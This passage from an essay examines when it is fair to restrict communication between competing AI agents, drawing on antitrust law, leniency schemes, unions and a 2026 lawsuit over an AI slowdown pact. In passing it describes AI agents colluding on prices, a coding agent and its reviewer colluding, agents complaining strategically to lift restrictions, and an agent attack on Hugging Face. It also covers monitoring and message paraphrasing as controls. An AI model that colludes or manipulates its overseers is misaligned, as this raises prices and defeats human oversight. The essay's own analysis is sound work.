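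Human employees clearly have interests, which makes contests between them harder to justify. Heath thinks managers owe people inside the firm more restraint than they owe its competitors, because managers often have great power over their subordinates' lives. In economists' accounts of a principal who pits two workers against each other, the workers' effort and disappointment are real burdens. If an AI agent has no interests, the company can leave out these burdens and consider only how the restriction affects the company and others affected by its software.

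The cleaning firms' agents may have no interests either, but their scores measure their principals' profits. The firms lose money when the hospital stops the agents from communicating, and that loss matters even if the agents themselves aren't harmed. An agent's principal can normally restrict it just by deciding to, but anyone else who restricts it against the principal's interest needs the principal's consent or some public authority.

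Firms can't defend collusion by pointing out that their agents were loyal. Heath accepts that managers have a special duty to serve a company's owners, but holds that they may not do so by exploiting market failures. Managers who aren't allowed to agree on a price with each other don't gain that right by delegating the agreement to software.

The simplest justification for the hospital's rules is that the firms consent to them. A firm that enters the tender accepts sealed bids and a ban on messages, and one that dislikes these terms can look for work elsewhere. This is reasonably convincing if the hospital explains its rules beforehand and the firms have other customers. It is less convincing for an online marketplace when most sellers have no good alternative. Applbaum, whom Heath quotes, observes that people with poor alternatives don't consent to the rules of a game just because they expect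 them. For example, a person buying a used car may expect the dealer to lie without having given the dealer permission to do so.

Consent also covers only what the firms have agreed to. The hospital can control its own bidding software, but it can't forbid the firms' agents from meeting on another platform, and it can't demand their private logs. A legislature can make rules that bind firms whether or not they enter the tender. Vanberg compares a democratic state to a cooperative whose members own it jointly and adopt rules for their mutual benefit. On this view, the state's authority to restrict the firms ultimately comes from the citizens, who include the firms' owners and the hospital's patients.

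### Dilemmas that the law creates on purpose

Antitrust law uses this authority to keep sellers from escaping their dilemma. Courts won't enforce a price-fixing agreement and may also punish the firms that make one. The legal scholar Peter Whelan reports that officials at the US Department of Justice regard "stiff prison sentences" as the best deterrent to price-fixing and bid-rigging. MacCulloch (2012), in *The cartel offence*, argues that a criminal offence can't be designed only to deter and must centre on the real wrongdoing. So even a very effective punishment needs a justification like the cheating argument.

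Cartel leniency programmes go further and create a new dilemma for firms that have already colluded. The first member to report the cartel and cooperate can typically escape punishment, while the others can get a reduced punishment at most.

Suppose two firms in a cartel each face a fine of 100. If neither reports it, the authority has a 20% chance of proving its case, so each expects to lose 20. If only one reports, it pays nothing and the other pays 100. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 50.

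| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | −20, −20 | −100, 0 |
| **A reports** | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

Without leniency, a firm that reported its cartel would guarantee its own fine. The authority therefore offers leniency for reporting, much like the district attorney's offer in the prisoner's dilemma. Each firm then does better by reporting, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither reported.

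The offer is less powerful while the cartel is still making money. If each firm expects another 30 in profit as long as neither reports, staying silent together is worth 10 to each. Reporting alone is still worth 0, so a firm that trusts its partner will now stay silent. But it needs a lot of trust. If *p* is the chance that the partner stays silent, silence is the better choice only if

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) ≥ −50(1 − *p*),

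which means *p* must be at least 5/6. The firms are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and talking can help them because each wants to stay silent if it can be sure of the other. An authority that searches both offices on the same morning gives them little time to reassure each other.

Leniency could also be useful when AI agents collude, because the offer goes to the firms that own them. A fine may not deter an agent, but a firm that might have to pay one has a reason to read its agent's logs before its rival does the same. If the firm finds an agreement in the logs, it can report the cartel even though neither agent would have reported the other.

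These laws are a good precedent for restricting agents that would otherwise fix prices, but a weaker one for cutting off all contact between them. Leniency programmes put pressure on firms that have something to confess, whereas sealed bids and closed channels also affect firms that have done nothing wrong. Competition law also allows some useful agreements between rivals, and European law has exempted some research agreements from its ban. Crowe and Jedličková exclude joint ventures and shared research from their account of what is wrong with cartels, because these can benefit society even when they limit competition. If the hospital forbids all contact to prevent collusion, it also loses honest joint bids and has to justify that loss.

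## When the justification fails

Rules that keep sellers apart rely on the assumptions that competition benefits other people and that the sellers can reasonably be asked to bear their losses. Critics of competition mostly attack the assumption about losses, but the assumption about benefits can also fail, even in a game with the same payoffs as the hospital's tender.

### Competing for things people need

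Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, argues that institutions can mistreat people by making them struggle against each other for important goods. He thinks this is a wrong in itself, separate from any loss of liberty or equality.

Hussain's main example is a democracy that considers replacing free public health care with private insurance, which people would have to buy out of their earnings. If there are more job seekers than jobs, anyone who gets a job may deprive someone else's family of health care. Job seekers who care about the others can't act on that concern without putting their own families at risk. Under Hussain's theory, the Estrangement Account, a democracy's institutions should leave room for citizens to care about each other, much as a poker game among friends should stay friendly.

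He also denies that scarcity alone creates rivalry. Suppose two people need a kidney and only one kidney is available. If a lottery decides who gets it, neither can do anything to take it from the other, but if they have to play tennis for it, each can survive only by beating the other. Similarly, the hospital has only one cleaning contract to award, but it chose to make the firms compete for it.

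The hospital has a good reason to hold a tender, because the bids help reveal what the cleaning costs. The result of a tennis match doesn't show who needs the kidney more. If the hospital instead set a price and chose a firm by tossing a coin, it would have to ask both firms about their costs, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

Hussain accepts that competition is often good, but he objects to institutions that control access to important goods and that people can't easily leave. The cleaning firms' agents aren't citizens, and nothing suggests that they need the contract or would otherwise care about each other. But their principals might be in the position Hussain describes. If the owner of the losing firm can no longer afford health insurance, the tender has pitted two people against each other through their software.

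Letting the agents collude would be a poor remedy, because it would raise the price of cleaning, which the hospital and its patients would pay. Public health care would lower the stakes for both owners without raising that price. Hussain wants to defend this kind of policy.

His objection is stronger when agents compete for essentials on behalf of individuals. Suppose ten families have agents that submit sealed bids for the only eight flats in a town. Each family bids as much as it can afford, and two still end up without a home. If nobody can build more flats soon, sealing the bids mainly moves money from the families to the landlord. A lottery at a fixed rent would also leave two families homeless, but the families wouldn't have to outbid each other.

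The account depends on a relationship between citizens, which is an awkward limit. Freelancers in Poland and Brazil whose agents bid against each other for work aren't fellow citizens, but they may need the income as badly as two neighbours would. This suggests that the importance of the good and the difficulty of leaving matter even without shared citizenship.

### Efficient markets can still ruin people

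Heath's argument that the benefits of competition can outweigh competitors' losses faces a related objection. Endörfer and Larue (2022) point out in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that even a perfect market can do severe harm. They consider markets that are Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

In one example, Ann grows red apples and has no savings, while Bob grows blue ones. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red apples collapses, and Ann starves. The market is efficient both before and after the change, so efficiency can't justify what happens to her.

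Heath could reply that the government can tax Bob and support Ann. Endörfer and Larue answer that this weakens his case for markets, which is that markets can make some people better off without making anyone worse off. Bob might have to pay more in tax than he gained from the market.

The example isn't entirely fair to Heath, who defends competition as a whole rather than each change in price. Prices can't follow demand if someone cancels every price drop that hurts a seller. Under this defence, though, some people still lose so that others can gain, so it needs a limit on how much anyone can be made to lose. In the earlier market, where buyers gained 54 and sellers lost 36, the net gain was 18 whether the sellers were wealthy shareholders or a family that lost its home.

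Endörfer and Larue also think Heath's theory gives poor guidance in real markets. If managers may make only the deals that an efficient market would produce, they need information nobody has. If deals only have to benefit both sides, the standard is too low. For example, a rigged quote of $119,000 would pass, because the hospital would still prefer it to having no cleaners.

The point about information supports restricting communication, because a pricing agent can follow a rule against contacting its rivals even when it cannot work out the competitive price.

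Endörfer and Larue propose letting market participants make any mutually beneficial deal as long as they don't discriminate and don't exploit market failures in ways that foreseeably cause significant harm. Their proposal would presumably forbid fixing the price of insulin, but perhaps not the price of yachts. It is therefore more useful as a reminder to check how badly a rule could hurt the people it restricts than as a replacement for antitrust law.

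### Innocent suspects

The payoffs in Tucker's prisoner's dilemma don't depend on guilt, so two innocent suspects who care only about those payoffs will both confess. The real culprits then go free, and the public gains nothing from keeping the suspects apart.

The offer also makes the confessions useless as evidence. Suppose 80% of the pairs he questions are guilty, and everyone confesses. Then 80% of the confessions are true, which is what he would have guessed without asking. He would learn more by rewarding only confessions that include something he can check, such as where the stolen money is.

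The software company could make the same mistake if it questioned its coding and reviewing agents separately and rewarded either one for accusing the other of collusion. Honest agents would have as much reason to make accusations as dishonest ones. The company should reward only accusations that its logs or tests confirm.

### Workers who can't organise

Workers who agree not to accept less than a certain wage act much like the cleaning firms that agree on a quote, and employers gain by keeping the workers apart. Yet American antitrust law has an exemption for labour unions, and one economic argument for the exemption applies where a single employer dominates the labour market.

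Suppose each worker produces output worth 16 for the only employer in town, which has to pay everyone 4 + *L* to attract *L* workers. The employer's profit is (12 − *L*)*L*, which is highest when it hires six people at a wage of 10. If the workers agree not to work for less than 13, the employer can no longer lower the wage by hiring fewer people, so it hires all nine who are willing to work at that wage.

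| | Workers kept apart | Workers agree on a wage |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 10 | 13 |
| Workers hired | 6 | 9 |
| Employer's profit | 36 | 27 |
| Workers' gain | 18 | 40.5 |
| Total gain | 54 | 67.5 |

The workers' gain is what they earn above the least they would have accepted. Their agreement increases the total gain here, whereas the sellers' cartel in the earlier market reduced it. The result depends on the employer's power. If several employers already competed for workers and paid them 16, a union that demanded more would put its members out of work.

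Hussain's argument gives workers a further claim, because wages pay for necessities and few people can stop working. A freelance marketplace that forbids freelancers' agents to contact one another may therefore be preventing price-fixing, or stopping low-paid people from organising against a powerful client.

### A platform that profits from rivalry

An online marketplace might also restrict communication between sellers for its own benefit. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month, and each can pay the marketplace 4 to appear at the top of the search results. If only one pays, it takes 6 in profit from the other, so it ends up with 12 and the other with 4. If both pay, neither gains any sales and each ends up with 6.

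In this prisoner's dilemma, both sellers pay to advertise. If their agents could make a binding agreement not to advertise, each seller would keep 10. The marketplace therefore earns 8 a month by preventing such an agreement. If shoppers see the same goods at the same prices either way, they gain nothing from the rule.

The conclusion would be different if the advertisements helped shoppers find better products. The marketplace might also argue that agents allowed to discuss advertising would soon start discussing prices. That worry is reasonable, but the marketplace could let the sellers negotiate its fees in a supervised meeting while still forbidding them to discuss prices.

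### Rival AI companies that agree to slow down

Competition between AI companies may harm the public if it leads them to release dangerous systems. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies slow the development of their most capable systems to give safety research time to catch up. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he was worried about companies using AI to build more capable AI, and about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported the proposal the same day.

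Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

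The alleged agreement was unusually open for a cartel. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company didn't intend to wait for one. The complaint cites these remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

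The plaintiffs seek an injunction and triple damages. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026), so the dispute is partly about who may decide to slow AI down. The case was still at an early stage in November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

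AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Current and former officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law already permits legitimate safety work.

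Sharing information about dangers is easier to defend than agreeing on a pace of development. In 2014, American antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical details of cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq suggests this policy as a model for AI safety, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing legal protections would only partly cover it.

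*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One doubted that officials may weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid competitively, and the court rejected its defence that price competition would endanger public safety.

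But a slowdown could be worth more to the public than it costs. Suppose a delay would cost users $20 billion, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the real ones.

The companies know a lot about the danger, but they are poorly placed to make this decision for everyone else. If they all slow down, each can spend less on keeping up with the others, and rules designed around today's leaders could keep out new competitors. Their warnings may still be true, and a public authority could check them and bind companies that never joined the agreement. If a government won't do this, its ban on private agreements is harder to defend, because the ban leaves the companies in a race without dealing with the danger.

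### Telling fair restrictions from manipulative ones

The payoffs alone don't show whether a restriction is fair. Someone judging a restriction on AI agents should also ask:

- Who gains, and how much? The hospital's rules support competition that benefits the public, while the marketplace's rule only increases its own fees.
- Is the rule public? Principals can then decide whether to take part, and outsiders can object.
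- Does the restrictor deceive the agents, or only withhold information? Sealed bids withhold rivals' prices. Inventing a rival bid is deception.
- Have the affected principals accepted the rule, or can they leave? If they can do neither, the rule needs some public authority behind it.
- Would a milder rule work? If a mediator can remove offers to fix prices, the restrictor may not need to forbid all contact.
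- Can agents still report wrongdoing or danger? They don't need a channel to one another for this, but they do need one to somebody who can act.

Withholding information from agents is sometimes hard to distinguish from deceiving them. Heydari describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a program chose what information about past play to show language-model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Showing agents that few of their neighbours cooperated could encourage them to defect, so the program sometimes showed them only their latest moves with their partner. It also sometimes gave the two partners different information. The agents cooperated more and earned more in total than under the fixed disclosure rules in the experiment.

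Here, withholding information from the agents helped them. But a restrictor could also disclose information selectively to make agents compete harder. For example, a buyer could show each seller only the rounds in which its rival had cut its price. Every figure would be accurate, but a seller that believed it was seeing a fair sample would get a false impression of its rival.

Two AI cases give very different answers to these questions. In one, the hospital publishes its rules, seals the bids, forbids the cleaning firms' agents to message each other and gives them a way to report problems. In the other, a delivery company uses an AI agent to negotiate pay with couriers' agents. It secretly blocks contact between those agents and tells each one that another courier has offered to do the job for $5. The couriers, who would otherwise have earned $8, accept $5, and customers pay the same as before.

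| Question | Hospital | Delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | The hospital saves up to $40,000 per tender | The company keeps $3 more per delivery |
| Is the rule public? | Yes | No |
| Does it deceive? | No, it only hides the bids | Yes, it invents rival offers |
| Can principals accept or leave? | Firms choose whether to bid and have other customers | Couriers don't know about the rule and have few other employers |
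| Would a milder rule work? | Partly, since the hospital could allow declared joint bids | Yes, since the company could negotiate without blocking contact |
| Can agents report danger? | Yes, to the hospital | No, they can't even warn each other about an unsafe route |

The hospital's rules are legitimate overall, but the hospital should let small firms apply openly to bid together. The delivery company can't make its conduct acceptable by publishing its rule, because it would still be lying to the couriers' agents and keeping them from passing on warnings.

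Simply adding up the answers would be a mistake, because either deception or blocked safety warnings would be serious enough to make most restrictions unjustified, even if a customer also saves money. Being unable to leave is less decisive. People can't opt out of antitrust law either, although they can try to change it by voting.

### If the agents have welfare of their own

Some AI systems might one day have welfare of their own. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) note that many safety measures, including constraint, deception, surveillance and alteration, would raise ethical questions if used on humans or animals. They argue that making AI safe for people is in moderately strong tension with treating AI systems well, and that developers should look for measures that serve both aims.

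Several restrictions on communication fit this description, including closing channels between agents, monitoring the agents and possibly inspecting their internal states, and paraphrasing their messages. But these measures may not affect an agent as they would a person. An agent that doesn't need company might lose nothing by working alone, unlike a prisoner in solitary confinement, who misses other people.

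Competition for survival would be more worrying. In the experiment by Perrault and Wilder described earlier, language models had to earn credits to keep running. If such models had welfare and shutdown were bad for them, they would be competing for something important and unable to leave. Hussain's account still wouldn't strictly apply to them, because they aren't citizens, but that would be a weak excuse for making them compete.

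If agents had welfare, anyone restricting their communication would have to count the agents' losses along with everyone else's. The agents still wouldn't have a right to collude, just as human employees, who have welfare, may not help colleagues hide faulty work.

Copying makes those losses hard to count. Suppose a restriction harms an agent as much as losing $1 would harm a person, and there is a 10% chance that the agent has welfare. The expected harm to two agents is then 20 cents, far less than the $40,000 the hospital might save. But if a firm ran a million copies, the expected harm would be $100,000, and the firm could outweigh the benefit of almost any restriction by making more copies. The hospital could reply that a firm that creates extra agents for a restricted tender is responsible for what happens to them.

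Some measures would reduce both the risk of collusion and the possible harm to agents. The software company could reward its agents for their joint results, which would give them less reason to work against each other or the company. It could tell them that it monitors their messages, and let them report problems with their own treatment as well as with the code. Agents that want to collude might complain to get a restriction lifted, so the company would need other evidence of harm before lifting it.
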